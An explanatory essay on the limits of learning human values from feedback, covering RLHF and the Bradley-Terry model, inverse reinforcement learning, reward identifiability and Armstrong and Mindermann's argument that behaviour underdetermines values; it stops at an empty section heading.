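# What limits human nature and human inconsistency place on learning values from feedback

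## What it means to learn values from feedback

Preference learning is a family of methods for inferring what people value from their comparisons, ratings or behaviour. AI developers use it where nobody can write down in advance what a good result looks like. There is no formula for a tactful reply, for example, but most people can tell which of two replies is more tactful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI's ChatGPT made famous, developers collect many such judgements, fit a scoring rule to them and train a model to score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one of several training stages that now follow a language model's initial training on web text. Another stage rewards the model for correct answers to problems that a program can check.

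RLHF can learn values only if human judgements carry information about what people value, and there are reasons to question whether they do. People contradict themselves, answer differently when the wording changes, and come to want different things as they age. They may also share an inherited moral nature that limits what any of them could care about. How much of a problem each of these poses depends on how the learning system uses human judgements.

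### One judgement, from click to model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version of RLHF that became standard. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. The team then trained GPT-3, a language model that had only learned to continue text, to imitate those answers. The resulting model would reliably give an answer when asked a question, and the team then moved on to the comparisons.

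In an example from Lambert, a user writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The system produces two responses. Response A sympathises and suggests one practice run, then some rest. Response B tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A contractor reads both and picks A.

The dataset now has one more row, containing the prompt, the winner and the loser. It has no column for the contractor's reason or for how much better A seemed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes this second omission as a weakness of pairwise comparison. Some hesitation goes unrecorded too. In the experiments in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an AI agent's behaviour. They could mark one clip as better, the two as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare.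 The researchers left the pairs marked as impossible to compare out of the database.

From the rows the team builds a reward function: a rule that gives each response a number, meant to stand for how much people value it. Nobody writes this rule by hand. The team trains a second neural network, the reward model, to produce the numbers, and for that it needs an assumption that links numbers to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

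P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and e is about 2.718. The log-odds of choosing A equal the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of choosing A. If A's reward is higher by 1, then e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so people should choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the probability that one beats the other.

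Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the standard penalty for each comparison, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the choice. Suppose the reward model scores response A 1 point higher than response B. The penalty is 0.31 if the contractor picks A and 1.31 if the contractor picks B, in which case the fitting procedure narrows the gap between the scores. Ouyang and colleagues used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. After that much fitting, the network has learned which features of a response tend to win, and it can score responses that no contractor has read.

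A single click doesn't show how strongly someone prefers a response, so the formula infers a larger gap the more consistently people pick A. But if two responses are identical except for a typo, almost everyone will pick the clean one, and the gap will be large even though nobody cares very much. The 73% is also ambiguous, since it could describe a hundred people who each waver, or 73 people who would always pick A and 27 who would always pick B.

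In the last stage the reward model takes the contractor's place. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers subtract a penalty from the score for moving far from the starting model, because the reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike the text it learned from. In the ideal solution, which Rawat gives, training multiplies the odds that the model gives A and not B by e^(gap/λ), where gap is the difference in reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model starts out equally likely to give either response and the reward gap is 1, it ends up giving A 88% of the time with λ at 0.5, and more than 99.99% of the time with λ at 0.1. Real training only approximates this, but the arithmetic shows how people who split 73 to 27 can end up with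 a model that hardly ever gives the minority's answer.

This procedure has many variants. Developers usually repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons. Direct preference optimization drops the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. Some developers have another AI model do the comparing, so the judgements no longer come from a sample of people.

### Working backwards from behaviour

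Besides learning from comparisons, a system could watch what people do. Researchers describe this approach using the term "policy", which means what an agent does in each situation. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat set to keep a room at 70°F. Its policy might be to switch the heater on below 70 and off otherwise. Its reward function gives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and nothing when it is not. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the agent's observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

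When the inference is about a person rather than a thermostat, it has to allow for mistakes, since people do not always choose what they themselves would consider best. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common way to do this, called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to e^(β × the option's expected utility), where utility plays the role of reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are random when β is 0 and approach perfection as β grows. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model again. So RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning use different data but model people in much the same way, as having a reward function and acting on it with random errors.

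RLHF, though, aims to produce a score that developers can train on. As Rawat points out, it does not try to explain why the contractors chose as they did. A developer can be content with a score that yields a pleasant and useful assistant, but saying that the score represents human values is a larger claim.

### Choices, preferences and values

A smoker, who wishes she did not smoke, buys a pack of cigarettes one morning. Her purchase is a choice, an event that happens at a particular time and that anyone in the shop could observe.

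Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose one option over another, a liking for it, or an all-things-considered judgement in its favour. A smoker who thinks she shouldn't smoke is still disposed to choose the cigarette, whether or not she likes it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, cites research showing that wanting and liking have distinct neural processes, and that an intervention can suppress one without the other. The smoker's choice also conflicts with her considered judgement. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the same kind of conflict in 1971, using the example of a drug addict who desires the drug and also desires not to desire it.

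The same problem arises without addiction. Sotala also describes a test that puts two trays in front of a small child, one holding five treats and the other two. The child points to one tray and receives what is on the *other*. Three-year-olds often point to the five, although they understand the rule. An observer who inferred their preferences from their pointing would conclude that they want fewer treats.

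The smoker's judgement comes from her values, perhaps health or not being controlled by a habit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the philosophical distinction between thin and thick concepts. "Preference" is thin because it conveys only that one option ranks above another. Health, honesty and beauty are thick because they both describe and evaluate a thing, and so supply reasons for the ranking. Reasons matter because they carry over to new cases. A system that had learned only that this woman buys cigarettes might offer her a cheaper brand, while one that had learned what she cares about might offer her a nicotine patch, even if she had never seen one.

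The same problem has arisen in law. American landowners once had legal control over everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala argues that a record of the old preference about land would not have been enough to work out how to treat aircraft, because that required knowing why landowners wanted control.

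AI researchers often overlook these distinctions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences in place of values. The team drew its sample from papers that cite four influential works, most of them about training on human feedback, so heavy reliance on preferences is unsurprising. The annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. But the sample covers the line of research that produced RLHF, where the substitution is plainly routine. Ouyang and colleagues were more careful than most, writing that their procedure aligns a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

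### Three meanings of "constraint"

Someone who says that human nature constrains the learning of values could mean three quite different things.

One limit is on what the data can show. The person has a value, but the record fits more than one account of it. A harmless example is the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only differences between rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level. The ambiguity in Boltzmann rationality is less harmless. A person with a reward gap of 2 and a β of 1 has the same choice probabilities as a person with a gap of 1 and a β of 2, so choices alone can't distinguish a stronger preference from fewer mistakes. The smoker's receipts are ambiguous too, since they would look the same if she were perfectly happy to smoke. But there is a fact about what she wants, and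 a different source of evidence, such as asking her, might reveal it. When other evidence can't settle the ambiguity, the learner needs an added assumption about how people err.

There can also be a limit on what there is to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, separate faulty measurement from cases where there was nothing to measure. A contractor asked to rate a routine greeting for harm will give a number, with or without a view on it. Survey researchers call an answer given without a view a non-attitude. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must either stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may rank neither option above the other without thinking them equally good. If so, a better questionnaire will not find a ranking, though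 a forced choice would still add an entry to the dataset.

In its remaining meaning, a constraint is a restriction that human nature puts on the values people can have, whether or not anyone is trying to learn them. Sotala argues that evolution gave humans innate rewards for what was adaptive in the past, which is why tissue damage and hunger feel bad, and that people's values grow out of experience with these rewards. If something like this is right, many mathematically possible reward functions don't describe any human's values. If the restriction were known, it would make values easier to learn, because a learning system could rule out those functions before it saw any data. The restriction would be an obstacle mainly to someone who hoped to change what people value.

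These meanings are easy to confuse. Suppose a contractor rates the same response differently on Monday and Friday. The contractor may hold a firm value but be using a poor rating scale, or may have no settled view. We cannot tell which from the inconsistency alone, and neither possibility is evidence for or against innate morality.

### Five views

Philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have defended five main views on whether, and how far, values can be learned in this way:

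- Feedback reveals values: given enough comparisons or observed choices, and a sound model of how people choose, a learner can work out what they care about.
- Behaviour underdetermines values: the same conduct fits many combinations of aims and errors, so a learner needs premises that observation cannot supply.
- People construct their preferences when someone asks: they put an answer together from whatever considerations are salient at that moment.
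- Innate moral sentiment restricts values: inherited feelings of approval and disapproval towards conduct and character set bounds on what people can come to value.
- People learn their values, and could have learned others: with a different upbringing, culture or later experience, the same person would have cared about different things.

One can hold several of these views at once. On Sotala's account, for instance, evolution shaped what humans find rewarding, and each person's experience determines which concepts come to matter for their own sake.

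## The view that feedback can reveal what people value

Someone can believe that a learner can recover people's values from feedback and still accept that people act on impulse, out of habit and on false beliefs. On this view, a learner that knows how people's choices err can correct for the errors, just as someone who knows how a faulty thermometer errs can correct its reading.

### Errors that average out

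The simplest account of human error is noisy rationality, which holds that people err at random, and less often as the difference in value between two options grows. Both the Bradley-Terry model and Boltzmann rationality are based on this assumption.

If noisy rationality is right, an observer can learn what people value despite their mistakes by watching enough repeated choices. Suppose a woman's reward for porridge is 1 higher than her reward for toast, which gives her a 73% chance of picking porridge each morning. An observer learns very little from ten mornings, since she might easily pick porridge five times or nine. Over 10,000 mornings, her share of porridge will almost certainly fall within two percentage points of 73%, which puts the reward gap between 0.9 and 1.1. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the general result. If an observer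 counts how often an agent takes each action in each situation, and every situation keeps recurring, the observed frequencies converge on the agent's true policy.

The mistakes are useful. A woman who never erred would pick porridge every morning whether she liked it slightly more than toast or vastly more, so her choices would show the order of her preferences but not their strength. They might not even show the order. As Cao and colleagues point out, a reward function that gives every action the same number makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with anything a perfect chooser does.

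The noise also doesn't have to be error. Perhaps the woman always picks what is best for her that morning, but her appetite varies in ways the observer can't see. Economists have long modelled choice this way. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if the hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, this woman and one who chooses with Boltzmann randomness produce exactly the same data. Someone who thinks values can be recovered from feedback can therefore use the Boltzmann formula without deciding which of the two she is.

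But averaging removes only errors that have no consistent direction. The three-year-olds in the two-tray test err in the same direction each time, so more trials would make a naive observer surer of the wrong conclusion. Averaging also doesn't help when someone consistently chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

### Putting the bias into the model

If people make a systematic error and we know what it is, we can include it in our model of how they choose. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for giving in to temptation.

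They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting. In its simplest form, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. So $110 tomorrow counts for $55 today, and a person would rather have $100 now. But $100 in 30 days counts for about $3.23 and $110 in 31 days for about $3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and take the $100.

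Evans and colleagues applied this to a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café, which passes one of the donut branches, and she goes in and eats there. Her path makes little sense if she simply wanted to eat at the café, or if she simply wanted a donut, because the other branch was closer to where she started.

Made-up numbers can illustrate how temptation explains it. The nearer donut branch is two steps from Alice's starting point, the other branch is three, and the café is five. A donut is worth 6 to her and a café meal 15, but each counts for its worth divided by one plus the number of steps to it. At the start, the nearest donut counts for 6/3 = 2 and the café for 15/6 = 2.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second branch, the donut counts for 6 and the café, still two steps away, for 15/3 = 5,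 so she goes in for the donut.

An observer who knows how Alice discounts can reason backwards from her choice to her values. If the café meal had been worth less than 12 to her, she would have gone to the nearer donut branch at the start. If it had been worth more than 18, she would have walked past the second branch. So the observer can infer from this one lunch that she values the café meal two to three times as much as the donut.

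A real observer does not know in advance whether someone is tempted, misinformed or careless. The program that Evans and colleagues wrote therefore compares many possible agents. Each agent has a set of utilities and beliefs, a strength of discounting, an amount of random error and a type. Some types do not discount at all, some fail to foresee their own weakness, as Alice did, and some foresee it and take a longer route to avoid the donut shop. The program calculates how likely each agent would be to take the observed path, and gives more probability to the agents that explain the path best.

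In one test the agent ate at the donut shop twice and took the longer route to the café once. The full model, which included temptation, gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts, as simply counting choices would suggest, and treated the café trip as noise.

This is a good demonstration that the most frequent choice need not be the most valued one, but there is little evidence that the program gets values right. Evans and colleagues compared it with 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% of whom inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so it isn't clear that most people in general would agree. The comparison also measures agreement with human guesses about a fictional character, and the researchers called for other measures.

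In another experiment, people who saw only one trip wrote their own explanations. Many suggested that the agent didn't know about the nearer branch, or liked the donuts at the second branch more. The program also rated these explanations higher than temptation, because temptation produces Alice's path only if the values fall in a narrow range, such as the 12 to 18 above.

### What a correct model recovers

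Even with an exactly correct model of the chooser and unlimited data, an observer can't always recover the whole reward function, because people do many things for the sake of what comes next. A woman who walks to a bakery might enjoy the walk or want the bread.

To state the problem exactly, call the situation a person is in a state, s, and what they do there an action, a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts now. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one can change a reward function in the following way without changing which policy is best:

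r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over the possible next states, and Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. The potential works like a loan that a person receives on entering a state and repays on leaving it. Over a whole sequence of choices, these amounts cancel, except for the starting state's, which no choice can affect. Ng and colleagues wanted to know which extra rewards developers can add to guide an agent in training without changing its goal. They showed that, apart from rescaling the reward, only this kind of change preserves the goal in every environment.

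Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding result for noisy choosers. If the environment and the amount of noise are known, the reward functions that fit a policy are exactly those that differ by a potential. Counting unknowns shows why. A problem with 10 states and 4 actions in each has 40 unknown rewards. The probabilities of the 4 actions must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 3 independent numbers per state, or 30 in total. The other 10 unknowns are the potentials, one for each state. In a one-off choice nothing comes next, so γ is effectively 0 and only one arbitrary constant per state is left undetermined, which is the harmless constant per prompt in RLHF.

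In longer sequences the ambiguity can matter. Each morning the woman either sets out for the bakery or stays at home. At the bakery she either buys bread or leaves without it, which ends her choices for the day. On one account of her values, bread is worth 10 and everything else is worth 0. If γ is 0.9 and we give the bakery a potential of 10, the formula turns this into a rival account, on which setting out is worth 9, buying bread is worth 0 and leaving without bread is worth −10. The rival account describes a woman who loves setting out, doesn't care about bread and hates leaving empty-handed. Both accounts predict the same odds for every choice she makes, so watching her for more mornings will never show which is right.

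This is harmless as long as nothing in her town changes. Going to the bakery and buying bread is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on the bread account and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 on the rival. Staying at home is worth 0 on both. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove the general result that, in a fixed environment, all the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour give the same difference in value between any two policies. A system that only needs to compare plans within that environment can use any of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) takes the same approach to other data sources, judging an ambiguity by whether it affects the intended use.

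Now suppose the road closes, and setting out only brings the woman back home. If she wants bread, she should be indifferent between setting out and staying in. The rival account still gives setting out a value of 9, so it predicts that she will keep doing so on more than 99.9% of mornings. The deposit no longer cancels, because she collects it without reaching the bakery. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that two reward functions can predict exactly the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour once actions have different consequences. An assistant that relied on the rival account to help her would have no reason to bring her bread.

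One remedy is to watch the woman while the road is closed. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or in many cases with two different discount factors, determines that function up to a constant. Another remedy, common in economics, is to assume the value of one action in every state. Kang describes this as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent, but Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". In the bakery, assuming that leaving without bread is worth 0 selects the bread account, and assuming that buying bread is worth 0 selects the rival. Both assumptions fit her past behaviour perfectly, as Kang's point implies, but only one can be right about what she does when the road closes. Rawat and Rust's warning therefore matters more for a system that has to act in new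 conditions.

### Watching someone who is still learning

These results assume that people already know what they like, but someone new to a film genre doesn't. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied this case mathematically in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. In their model, a learner repeatedly picks an option and finds out how rewarding it was. A predictor sees only the picks and tries to work out the rewards.

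They began with the weak assumption that the learner has "no regret". This means that the average amount she loses by not having picked the best option from the start shrinks towards zero. The assumption is enough for the predictor to find her favourite by simply guessing that whatever she picked last is the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predictor's total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the limit on the learner's total loss.

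The predictor can't learn much else. Imagine a viewer who watches a thriller every night. She has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 to her and every other genre is worth 0, or if she likes all genres equally. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, and no estimate can be close to both sets of values, so in at least one case the predictor's error will never shrink, however long it observes her.

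Abdel Sadek and colleagues then made the stronger assumption that the learner picks with Boltzmann probabilities based on her current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth. She now keeps trying the other genres, and more often picks the ones she thinks are better. The predictor can estimate the reward of every option by tallying her picks and taking logarithms. If the learner's accumulated error grows no faster than the square root of the number of picks, the same limit holds for the predictor's, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. With a hundred times as many picks, the average error therefore falls roughly tenfold.

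This is a real advance on assuming that people start out as experts, but the guarantee holds only if the predictor knows β, the learner's reliability, and fixes the sum of the rewards in advance, because it can't infer either from the picks. The guarantee is weakest when the learner rarely picks some of the options. When there are several states, the method recovers the long-run value of each action, which combines its immediate reward with what follows, so it would not tell us whether the woman wanted the bread or the walk.

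### The argument from prediction

A more practical argument that values can be recovered is that reward functions inferred from behaviour already predict people's behaviour well and are useful to them. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips recorded by Google Maps. The function captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

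That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that human choices are too erratic to learn from. Travellers revealed through their trips how much a hill matters to them, though they could never have written it down. But route choice is a favourable case, because people make the same kind of decision repeatedly and few who avoid hills wish they didn't.

Accurate prediction alone is weak evidence that a learner has found someone's values. Rawat and Rust demonstrate this by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward function reproduces the person's behaviour perfectly, but it is only a record of that behaviour on a logarithmic scale. For the woman with the bakery, it would score setting out at almost exactly 0 and staying at home at about −9, as if she strongly disliked spending the morning there.

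Predicting behaviour in new conditions is a better test, since the bread account and its rival predict different behaviour when the road closes. Economists infer preferences largely to make such predictions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars and so has little record of how people behave when the tax is low. The researchers inferred car buyers' preferences from behaviour under the high tax, then simulated other policies. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce pollution. They could not have made that forecast from past purchases without an account of what buyers want. But the result comes from a simulation, so it can't confirm that the inferred preferences are correct.

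Even accurate predictions of people's choices can't show whether those choices reflect a value or a mistake that people repeat across situations. A model of the smoker might correctly predict where she will buy cigarettes when her usual shop closes, and how many she will buy when the price goes up. It could do so without representing her wish to stop, a danger that Evans and colleagues also point out. Similarly, if contractors tend to favour confident answers, an RLHF reward model that predicts their choices accurately will give confident answers higher scores.

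### How accurate the model of error has to be

All of this depends on a roughly correct model of how people err, and Alice's lunch gives some idea of how rough the model can be. The calculation assumed that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. The café meal must be worth between 10.5 and 12 to her if she discounts half as steeply, at 1/(1 + 0.5d), and between 13.2 and 30 if she discounts twice as steeply, at 1/(1 + 2d). The donut is worth 6 in every case, so a moderate mistake about her discounting changes how strongly she seems to prefer the café, but not whether she seems to prefer it. Leaving temptation out of the model is a much more serious mistake, which was enough to reverse the conclusion in the test with three trips.

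The standard model is certainly wrong in some respects. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate the value of every option exactly to make mistakes in the right proportions, and people with limited time and attention do not decide that way. A defender of recovery can reply that the model only has to be close enough for the purpose, and it seems to be close enough for choosing a driving route.

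It is harder to say where a better model would come from. Evans and colleagues based theirs on decades of psychological research on temptation, and compared its conclusions with those other people drew from the same behaviour. They could not have inferred the model from Alice's path alone, because many combinations of wants and errors could explain that path.

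## The view that behaviour alone cannot settle what people value

Tom eats a slice of cake every night, and every morning he says he wishes he hadn't. He may value his health and give in to temptation, or he may enjoy the cake enough to put up with the regret. People who think that behaviour underdetermines values hold that a learner can't decide between these accounts from behaviour alone, however much it observes. It also needs a further premise, such as the theory of temptation in Alice's case.

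Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) gave a mathematical argument for this view in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the learner already knows the person's whole policy, so it can predict what Tom will do in every situation and would learn nothing from watching him for longer. His policy includes what he says, so if someone asks him at breakfast whether he wants help giving up cake, his answer is one more piece of behaviour the learner has to interpret.

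### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The learner's task is to find the right pair.

They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. For the proof, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R.

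Someone could use this to defend the claim that Tom cares only about collecting stamps but is very bad at it, because his planner turns every possible aim into eating cake at night and regretting it in the morning. Nothing Tom does could refute this account, because it predicts all of his behaviour correctly.

If the planner is known, a learner can recover the reward function up to a potential, and watching the person in a second environment can often remove that ambiguity. But a second environment doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because the stamp collector's planner can specify what Tom does in every environment.

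Armstrong and Mindermann describe three compatible pairs that are especially easy to construct, which they call degenerate. The first combines an indifferent planner, which ignores the reward function and always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The third combines an anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function. The table lists these pairs with the two ordinary accounts of Tom and a reversed version of the weak-willed account.

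| Account | What Tom wants | How he acts on it | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | Cake, even at the price of a bad morning | Sensibly | Keep cake in the house |
| Weak-willed | Good health, more than cake | Sensibly, except at night | Keep cake out of the house |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Eats and regrets regardless | Anything at all |
| Greedy | To eat at night and express regret in the morning | Always takes the highest immediate reward | Help him do both |
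| Anti-greedy | Not to eat at night or express regret in the morning | Always takes the lowest immediate reward | Prevent both |
| Reversed weak-willed | Bad health, more than he wants to avoid cake | Against his own wants, except at night | Ruin his health |

All six accounts predict the same behaviour, but they imply conflicting actions for an assistant. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. The assistant can hedge, perhaps by keeping a small cake on a high shelf, but this can at best halve the worst-case loss.

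### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Any set of observations fits endless absurd theories, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simpler theories, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann make the surprising claim that simplicity doesn't favour sensible accounts of Tom over absurd ones, such as the theory that he is a hopeless stamp collector.

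They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the shortest program for Tom's true planner and reward function is 1,000,000 bits long, and that adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function takes 100 bits. This gives a program for his policy. Another 100 bits can turn the policy into an indifferent planner with a reward of zero, so the indifferent account needs at most 1,000,200 bits. The same reasoning works for the greedy and anti-greedy accounts, whatever the true account is, so no compatible account can be much simpler than these three.

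Reversing an account takes even less code. We can turn a program for the weak-willed account into a program for its reversal by putting one minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what Tom values from its exact opposite.

These results are less secure than the theorem that every reward fits every policy, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true account of Tom is the single symbol 0 and every other account is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as applying a planner or reversing a sign add only a few bits. They have a proof under that assumption, but no formal test of how few bits is few enough, which they say is a matter of intuition. This is a real gap, but it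 does little to support the hope that simplicity will identify Tom's values. These steps are short in ordinary programming languages, and anyone who chose a language because it made the true account short would already need to know the true account.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true account is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against it. They argue that a full account of human error would need a great deal of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include the size of each such effect. They also point out that nobody has found a simple rule for getting from behaviour to values, despite a long search. These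 points make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it. The main argument doesn't depend on it, since a learner would have no reason to prefer the true account even if it were as simple as its rivals.

Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. We could count a program's running time as well as its length, but the indifferent account takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself. We could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude the three degenerate pairs. But a mixture, such as a Tom who is indifferent at night and greedy in the morning, might still meet this requirement.

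### Unlimited data and the model of mistakes

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiments with video clips, reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because a real learner would have far less to go on, and he argued that it remains wide open.

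Christiano reasons that if an assistant only had to do as well as Tom, it could copy him, and a more accurate model of Tom would always be better. But a perfect copy would also eat cake every night, as Tom does. An assistant meant to do better needs to know which parts of his behaviour to keep and which to discard, and a model of his mistakes provides this. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Developers can't obtain one by training for accurate prediction, because every account in the table predicts Tom's behaviour perfectly.

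The same limit applies to RLHF, where the reward model learns the contractors' consistent biases along with their values. Comparisons alone can't separate how much people value an option from how much attention they gave it. A developer who wants a language model to do better than the contractors' quick judgements has to decide which of their tendencies are mistakes, and more comparisons of the same kind won't settle that.

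### Shared judgements about irrationality

People draw conclusions about each other's values every day, and they often agree. Most of Tom's friends would probably call him weak-willed, and none would call him a stamp collector. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this agreement is compatible with the theorem, which applies to human observers too. If Tom's friends agree, they must share some assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to fail. These assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, must go beyond a preference for simplicity.

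The theorem therefore still holds under this reply, but it is less discouraging. If people share these assumptions, developers might be able to give them to a learner. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare this to training a system on partly labelled data, with the normative assumptions as the labels. One of their examples is that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand, so developers would have to try out some assumptions, see what the system learned and revise them.

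A quicker method would be to collect people's judgements about who is acting irrationally and have the system learn from those. This still needs the normative assumption that the judgements are right, but that one assumption would replace a great many separate ones.

Its weakness is that people's verdicts vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 experiment, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people describe their own values. One of Tom's friends might think his problem is the cake, and another might think it is the guilt. They could agree on every fact about his behaviour and still want an assistant to do different things. Shared assumptions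 easily rule out the stamp collector, but they help much less with a disagreement like this one, where an assistant would need them most.

### Evidence from brains and evolution

The theorem concerns what a learner can infer from a policy, and there is other evidence about people. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the theorem with a poker player who has a full house. Only one hand could beat hers, but her opponent has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. If she wants money, she must have judged from the cards that she would probably win. If she is in love with her opponent and wants him to win, she must have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. Her call is consistent with both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites for this decision.

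They then write out two short programs she might be following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone who could read her program would know whether she wanted to win or lose.

The theorem does not apply to evidence of this kind, because such evidence distinguishes people whose behaviour is the same. If researchers could show that Tom's brain weighs the cake against his health before he opens the fridge, that would count against the indifferent account. But the poker programs are easy to read only because their variables are named for what they represent, such as the chance of winning. A brain has no such labels, so researchers would have to decide which activity represents a want and which represents a belief. They would also have to decide which wants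 count. If a scan showed that Tom craves the cake at night but hardly enjoys it, an assistant would still need to know whether to serve the craving, the enjoyment or the judgement he makes in the morning.

Evolution can help to explain why Tom craves sugar, so it is useful evidence about his planner, but treating its "goals" as his values is another normative assumption, and a bad one. Some researchers explain apparent biases as efficient uses of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. If they are right, we could work out what the brain was designed to achieve and treat any departure from it as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they think is clearly false. Christiano makes the same point. He writes that the likeliest principled answer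 to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wanted to know. An assistant that accepted this answer might urge Tom to have more children, whatever he thought about cake or his health.

### Ordinary cases

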